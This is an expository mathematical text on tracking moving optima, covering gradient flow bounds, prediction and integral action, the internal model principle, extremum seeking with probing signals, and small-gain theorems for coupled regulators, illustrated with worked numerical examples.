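Let J(x, t) be a cost that changes over time. Suppose that its curvature is at least m in every direction and that its minimizer p(t) moves at a speed of at most v. Gradient flow is x' = −∇J(x, t). Let r = |x − p| be the distance to the minimizer. The curvature condition gives ∇J · (x − p) ≥ mr², so the correction reduces r at a rate of at least mr, while the movement of p increases it at a rate of at most v:

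r' ≤ −mr + v.

This is the heated room's inequality with m in place of k and v in place of D. Hence

r(t) ≤ e^(−mt)r(0) + v/m.

With m = 2 and v = 0.5, the lasting error is at most 0.25. The function (x − 0.5t)² reaches this bound, because x settles 0.25 behind the minimizer, where the slope's magnitude equals the minimizer's speed. The bound holds however far the minimizer travels, since it depends only on m and the minimizer's speed v.

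Often we know how fast the data change but not how fast the optimum moves. *Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (Davydov, Centorrino and colleagues, 2023) treats systems x' = F(x, θ(t)) that are *contracting*, meaning that for a fixed θ any two trajectories approach each other at rate c or faster. If F changes by at most ℓ times the change in θ, the lasting error is at most ℓ/c² times the speed of θ. The rate c is squared because when c is smaller, the equilibrium can move farther for the same change in θ, and the state also follows it more slowly. For x' = −2x + θ with θ rising at speed 1, the equilibrium θ/2 moves at speed 0.5 and the lag is again 0.25.

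*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) extends the inequality to controllers that use an estimate of the state. It adds a constant multiple of the estimation error to the right-hand side, so an estimation error that converges to zero cannot cause the divergence in Teel and Hespanha's example.

The bound v/m is loose when the minimizer moves back and forth quickly. If m = 2 and p = sin(0.5t), the error oscillates with amplitude 0.24, close to the bound of 0.25. If p = sin(20t) with the same m, the bound is 10 but the amplitude is just under 1, about what it would be if the state stayed at zero.

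Costs with weaker slopes need other bounds. If the slope never exceeds 1, as for √(1 + (x − p)²), gradient flow cannot follow a minimizer that moves faster than 1. At speed 0.5 the lag is 0.58, and at 0.99 it is 7. When the cost has several minima, gradient flow can lose track of the global minimizer even if the cost changes very slowly. For example, if the cost is x⁴/4 − x²/2 + cx and c rises gradually from −0.2 to 0.2, the global minimum jumps from the right-hand well to the left-hand one as c passes zero, but gradient flow stays on the right and ends up almost 2 away from it.

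### Following in steps

Suppose each step of an algorithm keeps a fraction q of the error, after which the target moves by at most s. The new error is at most q times the old one plus s, and summing the geometric series gives a lasting error of at most

s/(1 − q).

With q = 0.9 and s = 0.025, the bound is 0.25. An algorithm that reaches the minimum at every step (q = 0) still remains s behind, because it always solves the previous problem. *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting* (2025) measures the error just after the correction instead of just after the move, which multiplies the bound by q.

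For gradient descent with step size η on costs with curvature between m and L, the contraction factor is q = 1 − ηm when η ≤ 2/(m + L). The lag is then at most s/(ηm), where s is the distance the minimum moves per step. *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods* (Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese, 2020) proves that this bound is tight. With the best step size, η = 2/(m + L), the bound equals (κ + 1)s/2, where κ = L/m. At κ = 100, it is about 50s.

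No method that relies only on gradients can guarantee a lag below (√κ − 1)s/2, or 4.5s at κ = 100. Madden and colleagues prove this in infinitely many dimensions and construct a method whose lag also grows like √κ. The method works on one cost for about 3.4√κ steps, then switches to the newest. It guarantees a lag of at most about 11.7√κ s, which is better than the guarantee for gradient descent only when κ exceeds about 540.

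Random gradient errors are another reason to keep the steps short. In the earlier example of stochastic gradient descent, with cost (z − p)²/2 and independent unit noise, suppose p moves by 0.01 per step.

| Step size η | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The best step size is about 0.07. Steps that shrink like 1/n eliminate the noise around a fixed minimum, but here they would leave z about 50 behind after 10,000 steps, and the lag would keep growing.

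*On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for all costs with curvature between m and L. The best step size in this bound grows as the two-thirds power of the drift, so a minimum that moves eight times as fast needs a step size four times as large. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) finds the same trade-off for the accumulated error, and notes that choosing the step size this way requires knowing the noise level and the total movement.

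### Predicting the movement

An algorithm can track a moving minimum without lag if the rate of change of the problem is available. For the cost (x − p)², adding a *feedforward* term p' to the gradient flow gives x' = −2(x − p) + p', and the error decays like e^(−2t) however fast p moves. Davydov and colleagues construct such a term for any smooth contracting system from the speed of θ and the derivatives of F, and prove that the error decays to zero exponentially. If the estimated speed is wrong, only the difference between the estimated and true speeds acts as a disturbance. In the example above, a 10% mistake about a speed of 0.5 leaves a lag of 0.025, compared with 0.25 without feedforward.

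Algorithms that read the problem at intervals of h can also use prediction. Without it, the minimum moves by up to vh between readings, so the lag is proportional to h. Extrapolating at the current velocity misses by at most ½ah², where a is the largest acceleration. *A Class of Prediction-Correction Methods for Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (2015) proves errors of order h² for methods that predict and then correct, and of order h⁴ in some cases. With an error of order h², reading the problem ten times as often cuts the error a hundredfold instead of tenfold. This improvement requires the problem to change smoothly. Without the extra smoothness, according to the survey *Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (2020), the worst-case error with prediction is merely no worse than with correction alone.

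### Integral action

A regulator can also learn about a disturbance from its own errors. In the heated room with k = 0.5 per hour, a constant draught of 1 °C per hour leaves an error of 2 °C. Now add an integrator, which subtracts the accumulated error from the heating:

x' = −0.5x − q + d, q' = x.

Here q is the accumulated error and no longer the fraction kept by a step. At equilibrium q' = 0, so x = 0, and the first equation gives q = d. The room therefore returns exactly to its setting under any constant draught, and q ends up equal to the draught, although no sensor measures the draught.

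Integral action is more robust than measuring the draught and heating against it. If the heater delivers 5% less heat than expected, a controller that relies on the measurement leaves 5% of the draught uncancelled and the room 0.1 °C off. An integrator keeps adjusting the heating until the error is gone.

The price appears at other frequencies. For a sine-wave disturbance of angular frequency ω, the integrator changes the amplification from 1/√(ω² + 0.25) to

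ω/√((1 − ω²)² + 0.25ω²).

At ω = 1, a period of about 6.3 hours, the amplification is 2 with the integrator and 0.89 without it. As with the slow-warming heater, the correction comes too late. For a daily cycle, the integrator reduces the swing from 1.8 °C to 0.28 °C. It reduces the swing at periods longer than about 8.9 hours and increases it at shorter ones, the kind of trade-off that Bode's integral imposes.

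### The internal model principle

If a regulator receives only the error as its input, its input is zero when it cancels a disturbance perfectly, so it must generate the cancelling signal by itself. An integrator can do this for a constant draught because it can hold any constant value with no input. A steadily growing draught requires two integrators, and a sine wave requires an oscillator of the same frequency. A room controller with a 24-hour oscillator can cancel a purely sinusoidal daily cycle of any strength and timing, provided that the complete loop is stable.

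Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general result, the *internal model principle*, for linear systems in 1976. If a regulator cancels a class of signals exactly, and still does so after small changes in the system's parameters, it must use feedback from the regulated quantity and contain a model of the dynamics that generate the signals. The controller that measures the draught does not meet the condition about small changes, because its cancellation fails as soon as the heater weakens.

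In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) proves a version of the principle for systems with finitely many states, using only sets and functions. He assumes that regulation is perfect, that the outside world influences the controller only through errors, and that the outside world's state can be inferred from the controller's behaviour. Each state of the outside world then corresponds to a different state of the controller, and the two change in step. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains this version to examine whether it is a *selection theorem*, a result showing that systems that perform well must have a certain internal structure.

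The principle gives only limited support to that idea. The "model" of a constant draught is a single stored number, and we can infer little from it about whether the controller represents anything else. The argument also depends on perfect regulation, but the proportional controller bounds the room's error without any model of the weather. Wonham himself says the principle represents only a primitive kind of intelligence, and he leaves learning and adaptation open.

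### Optimizers with an internal model

Gradient flow is an integrator, because x stays where it is when the gradient is zero. It therefore contains a model of a fixed minimum but not of a moving one. *The Internal Model Principle of Time-Varying Optimization* (Bianchin and Van Scoy, 2024) proves that, under smoothness and stability assumptions, an algorithm that receives only gradients can track a moving optimum exactly if and only if it contains a model of how the problem varies. The designer needs to know the law of variation, such as the period of a cycle, but not the cycle's current phase or amplitude. *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for algorithms that steer a physical system towards an optimum, and finds that many existing ones are exact only when the outside signals are constant. *Convex Synthesis of First-Order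 Methods for Time-Varying Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) builds the model into the algorithm, then designs the rest by solving a robust control problem.

For a minimum that moves at constant speed, a second integrator is enough:

x' = −∇J + u, u' = −½∇J.

With the cost (x − 0.5t)², u converges to 0.5 and the lag falls from 0.25 to zero, although nobody told the algorithm the speed. (If it has to find gradients by probing, it must keep probing as long as the minimum moves.)

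An approximate model may not be enough. Bianchin and Van Scoy point out that small mistakes in the model cause small errors when the signal is constant but can cause unbounded errors when it grows. For example, adding a slight pull of −0.01x towards zero to plain gradient flow on (x − p)² adds an error of about 0.5% of the minimum's distance from zero, so the error grows without bound if that distance does.

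Momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step over into the next, acts like a leaky second integrator. For a quadratic whose minimum moves in a straight line, Madden and colleagues calculate a lag of (1 − β)s/(ηm) with the standard "heavy-ball" form. With β = 0.9, that is a tenth of the lag of plain gradient descent with the same η. Yet Sahu and colleagues prove that momentum can make tracking worse, mostly because their theorems limit η in proportion to (1 − β)². Setting β = 0.9 therefore reduces the limit a hundredfold, and the straight-line lag at that limit is ten times that of plain gradient descent at its own limit. On a quadratic of fixed shape, steps much larger than these limits allow are stable with momentum.

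Momentum can also fail when the minimum does not move. Madden and colleagues alternate between two quadratics that have the same minimizer but swap their steep and shallow directions. Heavy-ball momentum with its usual parameters diverges if κ is 6 or more, while plain gradient descent with η = 1/L reaches the minimizer in two steps. Momentum fails here because the stored velocity reflects the shape of the previous cost, not the current one. For abrupt changes, Sahu and colleagues suggest resetting the momentum when it is persistently inconsistent with new gradients.

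### What a worst-case gain leaves out

Adding the integrator removes the room's error under constant draughts and reduces the daily swing by a factor of more than six. But it also raises the peak-to-peak gain from 2 to 2.56, which makes the controller worse in the worst case over all bounded disturbances. A draught that reverses in step with the integrator's own oscillation can push the room 2.56 °C from its setting, while a draught of the same strength could push it at most 2 °C without the integrator.

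The same happens with the moving minimum. The second integrator eliminates the lag at constant speed, but the guaranteed bound for all movements with speed up to 0.5 worsens from 0.25 to 0.37. The worst case is a minimum that moves steadily in one direction until the algorithm has adapted to its speed, and then reverses. These figures are appropriate when an opponent chooses the disturbance, but they understate how well the regulator handles weather that changes over days.

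We can recover some of this within ISS theory by choosing a different disturbance. Let w = q − d be the integrator's mistake about the draught. Then

x' = −0.5x − w, w' = x − d'.

The bound now depends only on the disturbance's rate of change d', and the lasting error is at most 2.6 times the largest value of d'. If the draught changes by at most 0.1 °C per hour each hour, the room stays within 0.26 °C of its setting in the long run, however strong the draught becomes. Without the integrator, the error would have no such limit. An ISS bound can therefore reflect the benefit of a regulator's internal model, but only if the analyst already knows which part of the disturbance the model covers and leaves that part out.

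When the analysis does not make this separation, using a prediction can even make the bound larger. *Feedforward Density-Driven Optimal Control (D2OC) for Tracking Time-Varying Distributions* (2026) proves an ultimate bound for agents that follow a moving distribution using feedforward. The bound treats the feedforward signal as one more disturbance, so it cannot account for how that signal cancels the lag. For some agents and controller settings, the bound does not certify any improvement, though the feedforward may still be effective.

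## Extremum seeking: optimizing by constant probing

The algorithms so far all used a gradient, even if an inaccurate one, but *extremum seeking* needs only the measured value of the cost. Engineers use it to get the most power out of solar panels, control automatic brakes and stabilize combustion. It finds the downhill direction by constantly varying the setting a little, much as someone tuning a radio turns the knob slightly both ways and moves it towards the clearer sound. Because the standard version never stops probing, it usually guarantees practical stability rather than convergence.

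### The probing loop

Let θ be the setting of a machine, θ* the unknown best setting, and y = (θ − θ*)² the measured cost. The algorithm keeps an estimate θ̂ of the best setting and does four things continuously:

1. It adds a small oscillation, the *probe*, so that θ = θ̂ + a sin ωt.
2. It measures the cost y.
3. It multiplies y by the same oscillation, sin ωt.
4. It moves the estimate against the result, θ̂' = −k·y·sin ωt, which averages the product over many cycles.

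If θ̂ is too high, the cost is larger when the probe is positive than when it is negative. The product is then positive on average, and θ̂ falls. If θ̂ is too low, the opposite happens.

With e = θ̂ − θ*, the product is

y sin ωt = e² sin ωt + 2ae sin² ωt + a² sin³ ωt.

Over a full cycle, sin ωt and sin³ ωt average to zero and sin² ωt averages to ½. If θ̂ hardly moves during one cycle, we can treat e as constant and replace the product by its average, which gives

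e' = −ka·e.

This step is called *averaging*. It shows that the error decays at rate ka, which is 1 for k = 10 and a = 0.1.

The terms that average to zero still make θ̂ ripple, with an amplitude proportional to 1/ω. At ω = 100 and e = 0, the ripple is below 0.001. If the minimum cost were 5 instead of 0, the constant would add a ripple of 5k/ω = 0.5, five times the probe's amplitude. Many versions therefore subtract a running average of the cost before multiplying.

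### How large the probe should be

Once θ̂ has reached θ*, the setting still oscillates around θ* with amplitude a, so the mean excess cost is a²/2, or 0.005 at a = 0.1. Halving a cuts this excess to a quarter but also halves the speed of convergence.

If the optimum is fixed, a user who can accept slow convergence would choose a very small probe. But if the optimum moves at speed v, θ̂ lags behind it by v/(ka), so a small probe amplitude a makes the lag large. The table shows the mean excess cost for k = 10 and v = 0.05.

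| Probe a | Rate ka | Cost of probing | Cost of lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0100 | 0.0113 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0006 | 0.0206 |

The best probe here is about 0.084.

A small probe also makes the algorithm more sensitive to disturbances in the measurement. A disturbance d sin ωt added to the measured cost has the same effect on the algorithm as a slope, so θ̂ settles d/(2a) away from the optimum. For d = 0.01, this error is 0.05 at a = 0.1 and 0.1 at a = 0.05. Disturbances at most other frequencies average out, so it helps to probe at a frequency where the machine itself causes little disturbance.

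Many designs multiply by (2/a) sin ωt instead of sin ωt. The average is then the true gradient, and the speed of convergence no longer depends on a. But dividing by a amplifies noise. If θ̂' = −(2K/a)·y·sin ωt and the measurement contains white noise of intensity σ, a fast probe leaves a mean excess cost of

a²/2 + Kσ²/(2a²).

For K = 1 and σ = 0.01, the best probe is a = 0.1, where each term is 0.005. Halving or doubling the probe roughly doubles the total.

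An asymmetric cost adds a bias. For y = e² + ce³, θ̂ settles near −3ca²/8, on the side where the cost rises more gently. This bias shrinks like a², so it is much smaller than the swing when the probe is small.

### Starting far from the optimum

Averaging assumes that θ̂ barely moves during a cycle. Far from the optimum, the term e² sin ωt can be so large that this fails. Keeping only that term gives e' = −ke² sin ωt, whose solution is

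1/e(t) = 1/e(0) + (k/ω)(1 − cos ωt).

If e(0) is below −ω/(2k), the right-hand side reaches zero within half a cycle, and e goes to minus infinity. With k = 10 and ω = 100, e diverges if it starts more than about 5 below the optimum. The cost there is so high that the first half of the probe cycle produces too large an update, which raises the cost further. Doubling ω doubles the safe range, but no fixed ω covers every starting point, so the guarantee is semiglobal, with parameters that depend on the range of starting points.

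McNamee and colleagues replace y with tanh(y), which limits the speed of θ̂ so that it cannot diverge in finite time. For small a, however, this variant follows the gradient of tanh(J), which is the gradient of the cost J divided by cosh²(J). For J = θ², the slope at θ = 3 drops from 6 to about 0.0000004. From a distant start, θ̂ no longer diverges in finite time, but it barely moves toward the minimum, and a small persistent disturbance could push it farther away.

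### From gradient flow to practical stability

*Exponential and Prescribed-Time Extremum Seeking with Unbiased Convergence* (Yilmaz, Diagne and Krstic, 2024) traces the method to the French inventor Maurice Leblanc in 1922. It was popular in the mid-twentieth century, but research then stagnated until Krstić and Wang published a stability proof in 2000. Their local proof expanded the cost around the optimum, using the quadratic term to show stability and the cubic term to estimate the bias. In 2006, Tan, Nešić and Mareels extended the result to any bounded set of starting points, provided that the probe is small, the adaptation is slow, and the cost always rises along every straight line away from the optimum.

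In 2025, McNamee and colleagues proved a more general theorem that relates three systems: the actual algorithm, its average over the probing, and the limit of that average as a goes to zero, which they call the *model-based* system. With the (2/a) sin ωt multiplier, this limit is exact gradient flow. If the model-based system is globally asymptotically stable, the actual algorithm is semiglobally practically stable. The designer first chooses a small enough a, then an ω large enough for that a.

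The theorem also assumes that the algorithm's rule is continuous and, for each a, bounded and Lipschitz on bounded regions. The average must approach the model-based rule uniformly on such regions as a shrinks. Averaging must also work equally well from every starting time. McNamee and colleagues show why with x' = −x + u(ωt), where u consists of pulses of height 1 that get longer but take up a shrinking share of the time. The long-run average of u is zero, which suggests that x converges to zero, but for any ω the pulses eventually last long enough to push x close to 1. Sine waves and their sums do not cause this problem.

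Earlier general frameworks estimated the derivatives on an intermediate time scale, slower than the probe but faster than the search. The new theorem does not need this intermediate scale, so the search can run closer to the speed of the probe. Nor does the designer have to analyse the average system, which can be misleading. For the cost θ₁⁴ + (θ₁ + θ₂)⁴, McNamee and colleagues probe the second setting three times as fast as the first and with a twelfth of the amplitude. The optimum is then unstable in the average system for every a > 0, but nearby states spiral outwards only to a cycle of radius 0.24a, well within the swing of the probe. Treating a, which the designer chooses, as a disturbance gives an ISS bound with a gain proportional to a.

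#### Slower guaranteed convergence

The proof reuses the Lyapunov function V of the model-based system. For a small enough a, probing reduces the rate at which V falls by at most a chosen fraction everywhere between an inner and an outer radius. The theorem therefore guarantees only the remaining fraction of the model-based speed.

This is a worst case, and probing can even help. For the cost θ⁴, the average system is

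θ̂' = −4Kθ̂³ − 3Ka²θ̂.

The second term comes from the probe and speeds up convergence. The proof does not use this term's sign, so it guarantees half the model-based speed down to a radius of 0.1 only for a < 0.082, although any a would achieve this.

### Machines with limited inputs

A real valve or motor has a limited range. Suppose the cost is θ², the machine's setting cannot go above 1, and θ̂ has reached 2. With a = 0.1, the setting stays at 1 throughout the cycle and the measured cost never changes, so the algorithm estimates a slope of zero and θ̂ stops moving. An *anti-windup* correction pulls θ̂ back in proportion to how far the commanded setting exceeds the limit.

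In *Multivariable Gradient-Based Extremum Seeking Control with Saturation Constraints*, Silva, Coutinho and colleagues (2025) design this correction and the gain together for systems with several inputs. They assume that the optimum lies strictly inside the limits, that the cost is locally quadratic, and that its matrix of second derivatives (the *Hessian*) lies in a known range. When a is small and ω is large, the error in the setting decays exponentially to order a + 1/ω, and the lasting excess cost is of order a² + 1/ω². In both expressions, the first term comes from the probe and the second from averaging.

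Far from the optimum, one step in the proof uses too favorable an approximation, because it treats the part of the command that exceeds the limit as constant over a cycle, although that part contains the probe. In the example above, the paper's average system would include the slope of 2 at the limit, but the measurements show no slope. Near the optimum, the command stays within the limits, so the error orders still hold for starting points close to it.

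The same paper limits the speed of θ̂ instead of the setting and obtains the same error orders for starts within a certain region. Silva and colleagues regard the speed limit as an advantage, and it prevents the finite-time divergence described above.

### Flat-bottomed costs

Gradient flow on θ⁴ converges slowly because the slope is almost zero near the optimum. The probe's extra term eventually makes the decay exponential, but at a rate of only 3Ka², or 0.03 for K = 1 and a = 0.1. *Extremum seeking with exponential convergence via high-order Lie bracket approximations* (Grushkovskaya and Eisa, 2026) achieves much faster exponential decay by using a higher derivative of the cost.

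To apply their idea to the quartic, we multiply the measured cost by sin 3ωt instead of sin ωt. Averaging then leaves only the part of the cost that oscillates three times as fast as the probe. Since sin³ ωt = (3 sin ωt − sin 3ωt)/4, that part comes from the cost's third derivative. For y = (e + a sin ωt)⁴, the average of y sin 3ωt is −a³e/2. This average is proportional to the error e itself, so moving θ̂ in proportion to the average makes the error decay exponentially. For a cost of degree m, they use the derivative of order m − 1 in the same way.

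In a simulation minimizing (x − 1)⁴/24 from x = 4, the new method converged within a few seconds. A Newton-based method, which also estimates the curvature, took more than 40 seconds, and the gradient-based method had not converged after 60. However, with the chosen parameters, x permanently swings by about 0.3 around the optimum. At the same rate of convergence, the required probing frequency grows as the inverse fourth power of the swing, so a swing one tenth the size would need a probe 10,000 times as fast. The swing matters less here than it would for a quadratic, because this function is so flat near its minimum that the swing adds only about 0.0001 to its value.

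The designer also has to know how flat the cost is, because the method for quartics relies on the third derivative. On a quadratic that derivative is zero, so the method would not move towards the optimum. Convergence is still only practical, since the error bound contains a fixed remainder, and Grushkovskaya and Eisa leave exact convergence for future work.

### A probe that fades away

Extremum seeking can converge exactly if the probe shrinks to zero while the algorithm can still estimate the slope. In the "unbiased" method of Yilmaz and colleagues, the probe is aα(t) sin ωt, where α(t) = α₀e^(−λt). The algorithm subtracts a running estimate of the cost from the measurement and multiplies the result by (2/(aα)) sin ωt. This multiplier grows to compensate for the probe's weakening effect on the measured cost.

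For the quadratic cost, averaging gives e' = −2Ke as before. The ratio of the error to the probe's scale, r = e/α, therefore obeys

r' = −(2K − λ)r,

which converges to zero only if 2K > λ. If the probe fades faster than this, the error grows relative to it, and eventually the oscillating terms that averaging neglects become larger than the error. For a general cost with several settings, the condition is that K exceed λ divided by the curvature at the optimum. Yilmaz and colleagues put it as "Learning needs to outpace the waning of the perturbation."

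The fading rate λ must also be less than half the rate at which the running estimate adapts, because the excess cost shrinks like α² and the estimate has to approach the minimum cost at least that fast. An optional filter on the gradient estimate must meet the same limit and slightly changes the condition on K. If the cost is smooth with nonzero curvature in every direction at the optimum and the probe is fast enough, the setting converges exactly to the optimum at rate λ, and the cost converges to its minimum at rate 2λ. The theorem is local, so the search must start close to the optimum with a small probe.

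Yilmaz and colleagues simulated a vehicle that seeks the source of a signal by measuring only the signal's strength. With a constant probe of 0.3, the vehicle kept circling the source at a distance. With a probe of 0.06 it got closer, but the large multiplier first sent it off quickly in the wrong direction. The fading probe avoided both problems. A second version of the method reaches the optimum by a deadline the user sets in advance, but its probing frequency grows without limit as the deadline approaches.

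A 2016 paper claimed exact convergence for a method that adjusts the probe according to the measured output, but a 2019 comment showed that the method can settle at points that are not optimal.

### When the optimum moves after the probe has faded

Yilmaz and colleagues point out that the limit of their unbiased method is not a stable equilibrium in the usual sense. The state converges to it only while the multiplier 1/α grows, and that growth makes the algorithm increasingly sensitive.

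Take K = 1, a = 0.1, ω = 100, λ = 1 and α₀ = 1, which satisfy the condition 2K > λ. The multiplier 2K/(aα) now plays the role of k in the earlier calculation of safe starts, so the largest safe error is about

ωaα/(4K).

The safe error is 2.5 at the beginning but only 0.0001 after ten units of time. If the optimum then jumps by more than that at the worst moment of the cycle, the search diverges within the same cycle. A slow, steady drift also causes trouble eventually, because the lag stays constant while the safe error shrinks to zero. Measurement noise causes trouble too, because the algorithm divides it by an ever smaller number.

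In a second simulation, the signal's source moved, and the vehicle with the fading probe failed to follow it. Yilmaz and colleagues fix this by letting α decay to a small positive floor β instead of zero. The vehicle then tracked the source, but convergence is again guaranteed only to a neighbourhood, with an error proportional to β and an excess cost proportional to β². In the example above, β = 0.1 leaves a mean excess cost of 0.00005 and tolerates jumps of up to about 0.25. A designer can thus choose β based on the largest jump that seems likely.

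Some older methods use advance knowledge of the minimum cost to make the oscillation vanish exactly at the optimum. If the optimum moves, the measured cost rises and the oscillation should resume by itself, as long as the minimum cost stays the same. If the minimum cost also changes, the old value no longer indicates when the oscillation should stop.

Extremum seeking can converge exactly to a moving optimum if the movement dies out quickly enough. Yilmaz, Diagne and Krstic (2024) prove this in *Asymptotic, Exponential, and Prescribed-Time Unbiasing in Seeking of Time-Varying Extrema* for a probe of constant frequency whose amplitude fades as e^(−λt). The optimum's speed and acceleration must decay faster than e^(−λt), and the first two time derivatives of the minimum cost must decay faster than e^(−2λt).

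The same paper proves exact tracking of an optimum that keeps moving, or even goes to infinity, using a probing frequency and an adaptation rate that both grow without limit. No real machine can sustain this growth indefinitely, so Yilmaz and colleagues suggest capping the growing quantities at values large enough for close tracking. With such a cap, some error again remains if the optimum keeps moving.

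## Regulators coupled to one another

When regulators are coupled, the error of one can disturb the others. A heated room warms the room next door, and a power station that changes its output shifts the grid frequency that other stations regulate. ISS suits this problem because the state of one system can be treated as a disturbance to another.

### One-way chains

Suppose first that influence runs in one direction only. As Teel and Hespanha's example showed, the pair can diverge even if each system is globally asymptotically stable when left alone. Mironchenko gives a simpler case:

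x₁' = −x₁ + x₂x₁², x₂' = −x₂.

With x₂ at zero, x₁ converges from every starting value, and x₂ always converges. But if x₁ starts at 3 and x₂ at 1, x₁ reaches infinity after 0.55 units of time. x₁ also reaches infinity in finite time whenever the product of the two starting values exceeds 2. This can happen because the x₁ equation is not ISS when x₂ is its disturbance. If x₂ is held constant at 0.01, for example, x₁ diverges from every starting value above 100.

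If both systems are ISS, the chain is ISS too. Let x' = g(x, d) and z' = f(z, x), so that d disturbs x and x disturbs z. Sontag proves the result by choosing ISS-Lyapunov functions U(x) and V(z) that match:

U' ≤ −2θ(|x|) + σ(|d|),
V' ≤ −α(|z|) + θ(|x|).

The same function θ appears in both lines. In terms of energy, x dissipates twice as much as it can supply to z. An arbitrary pair of Lyapunov functions won't have this property, but we can rescale them until they do. For linear systems with quadratic functions, multiplying U by a large enough constant is sufficient. Adding the two lines gives

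(U + V)' ≤ −θ(|x|) − α(|z|) + σ(|d|),

so U + V is an ISS-Lyapunov function for the chain. Repeating the argument covers a chain of any finite length.

Sontag uses this to stop the tumbling of a satellite that has thrusters for only two of its three axes. After a change of coordinates, his controller gives

x₁' = −x₁³ + z₂x₁² − z₃x₁ + z₂z₃,
z₂' = −z₂ + v₁, z₃' = −z₃ + v₂,

where x₁ is proportional to the rotation about the axis without thrusters, and v₁ and v₂ are errors in the thrusters. The equations for z₂ and z₃ are ISS because they are the heated room's equation with k = 1. The equation for x₁ is ISS because the cubic term outweighs all the others when x₁ is large. The satellite therefore stops rotating from every start if the thrusters are exact, and small thruster errors leave only a small rotation.

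A chain can still amplify a disturbance. Suppose each driver in a line of cars responds to the car ahead but overreacts by 10%, so that x' = −x + 1.1w, where x is the car's deviation from cruising speed and w is the deviation of the car ahead. If the first car is permanently 0.1 km/h too slow, the fiftieth car behind it ends up 11.7 km/h too slow. Every finite line is ISS, but its gain grows by 10% with each added car.

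### Closing the loop

Sontag's proof leaves some room for influence in the other direction. Suppose that the disturbance d on x comes from z, and that it is weak enough for σ(|d|) to stay below (1 − ε)α(|z|) for some ε > 0. Then

(U + V)' ≤ −θ(|x|) − εα(|z|),

and both states still converge to their targets. How strong the link back can be is the subject of *small-gain theorems*.

Zames (1966) proved the original small-gain theorem in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*. If the open-loop gain, the factor by which a signal can grow in one trip around the loop, is less than one, the closed loop is bounded. Nyquist's older criterion assesses the stability of a linear loop with fixed properties from how it amplifies and delays signals. Zames wanted to show that similar considerations govern loops that are nonlinear or change with time.

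The argument takes a few lines. Let X and Y be the largest errors of two regulators up to time t, and suppose that both start on target. If the regulators have gains a and b with respect to each other, and outside disturbances alone could cause errors of at most D₁ and D₂, then

X ≤ aY + D₁ and Y ≤ bX + D₂.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives X ≤ abX + aD₂ + D₁. If ab < 1, we can collect the X terms and divide:

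X ≤ (D₁ + aD₂)/(1 − ab).

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so the bound holds for all t. The terms in the expansion 1/(1 − ab) = 1 + ab + (ab)² + … correspond to the disturbance's repeated trips around the loop. Its effects add up to a finite total because each trip shrinks them.

### Two regulators

For a concrete case, take

x' = −x + ay + d₁,
y' = −y + bx + d₂,

with |d₁| and |d₂| at most 1. If the other regulator stays on target, each has a lasting error of at most 1. The table shows what happens when they are coupled. Without disturbance, the motion is governed by the eigenvalues −1 ± √(ab).

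| a | b | Undisturbed pair | Largest lasting error in x | Largest lasting error in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Decays at rate 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Decays at rate 0.13 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | Grows at rate 0.41 | No bound | No bound |
| 2 | −1 | Decays at rate 1, oscillating | 1.51 | 1.10 |

With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, an error shrinks to 0.75 of its size after one trip around the loop. The small-gain formula bounds the two regulators' errors by 6 and 10, and constant disturbances of 1 on both regulators produce exactly these errors. So the pair is stable, but the coupling makes one regulator's error six times as large and the other's ten times as large. It also slows the return to target, with the slowest error taking about 5.2 units of time to halve instead of 0.7. A designer who checks only that ab is below 1 could miss both effects.

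With a = 2 and b = 1, each regulator is still ISS with the other's error as its disturbance. The two targets are compatible, because x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. But an error doubles each time it goes around the loop, and almost any small deviation grows without limit.

Two negative couplings are just as dangerous. Suppose two people share an electric blanket with separate controls for each side, but the controls have been swapped. If one person feels cold and turns up the heat, the other side gets warmer. The other person gets too hot and turns down the control, which makes the first person even colder. With a = b = −2, the difference between the two sides grows at rate 1, though each side would settle if nobody touched the other control.

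With a = 2 and b = −1, the size of the round-trip gain is again 2, so the small-gain theorem does not guarantee stability. The pair is still stable, because the response that comes back opposes the original error. Without disturbance, the coupling adds 4xy to the derivative of V = x² + 2y² through x and subtracts 4xy through y, which leaves V' = −2V. The coupling only moves energy between the regulators, and *passivity* theory turns this idea into another test for stable connections. Here the coupling also reduces the largest lasting error in x, which would rise from 1.51 to 3 if the link from x to y were cut.

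The small-gain condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It uses only the size of each response, not its sign or timing, so it is cautious, but its guarantee still holds when the timing changes. If influences take time to travel between the regulators, the pair with a = 2 and b = −1 becomes unstable once the total delay around the loop exceeds about 1.57 units of time, because the opposing response then arrives too late. The pair with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5 stays stable for any delay, with the same bounds of 6 and 10. In *Input–Output Stability*, Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) see the strength of this kind of theory in how little information it requires about the parts of a loop.

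They also point out that stable parts do not guarantee a stable loop, as the pair with a = 2 and b = 1 shows. Nor are stable parts necessary, because feedback can stabilize a system that diverges on its own, as when a controller balances a pole.

### Nonlinear gains

Many ISS systems have no linear gain, so no single number describes how much an error changes as it goes around the loop. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, replaced the product ab with the composition of two gain functions. An error of size s in one system can cause an error of γ₂(s) in the other, which can in turn cause an error of γ₁(γ₂(s)) in the first. Roughly, if γ₁(γ₂(s)) is smaller than s for every s > 0, the loop is ISS with respect to outside disturbances.

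Grüne gives an example that couples a linear regulator to a cubic one:

x' = −x + y³/2,
y' = −y³ + x.

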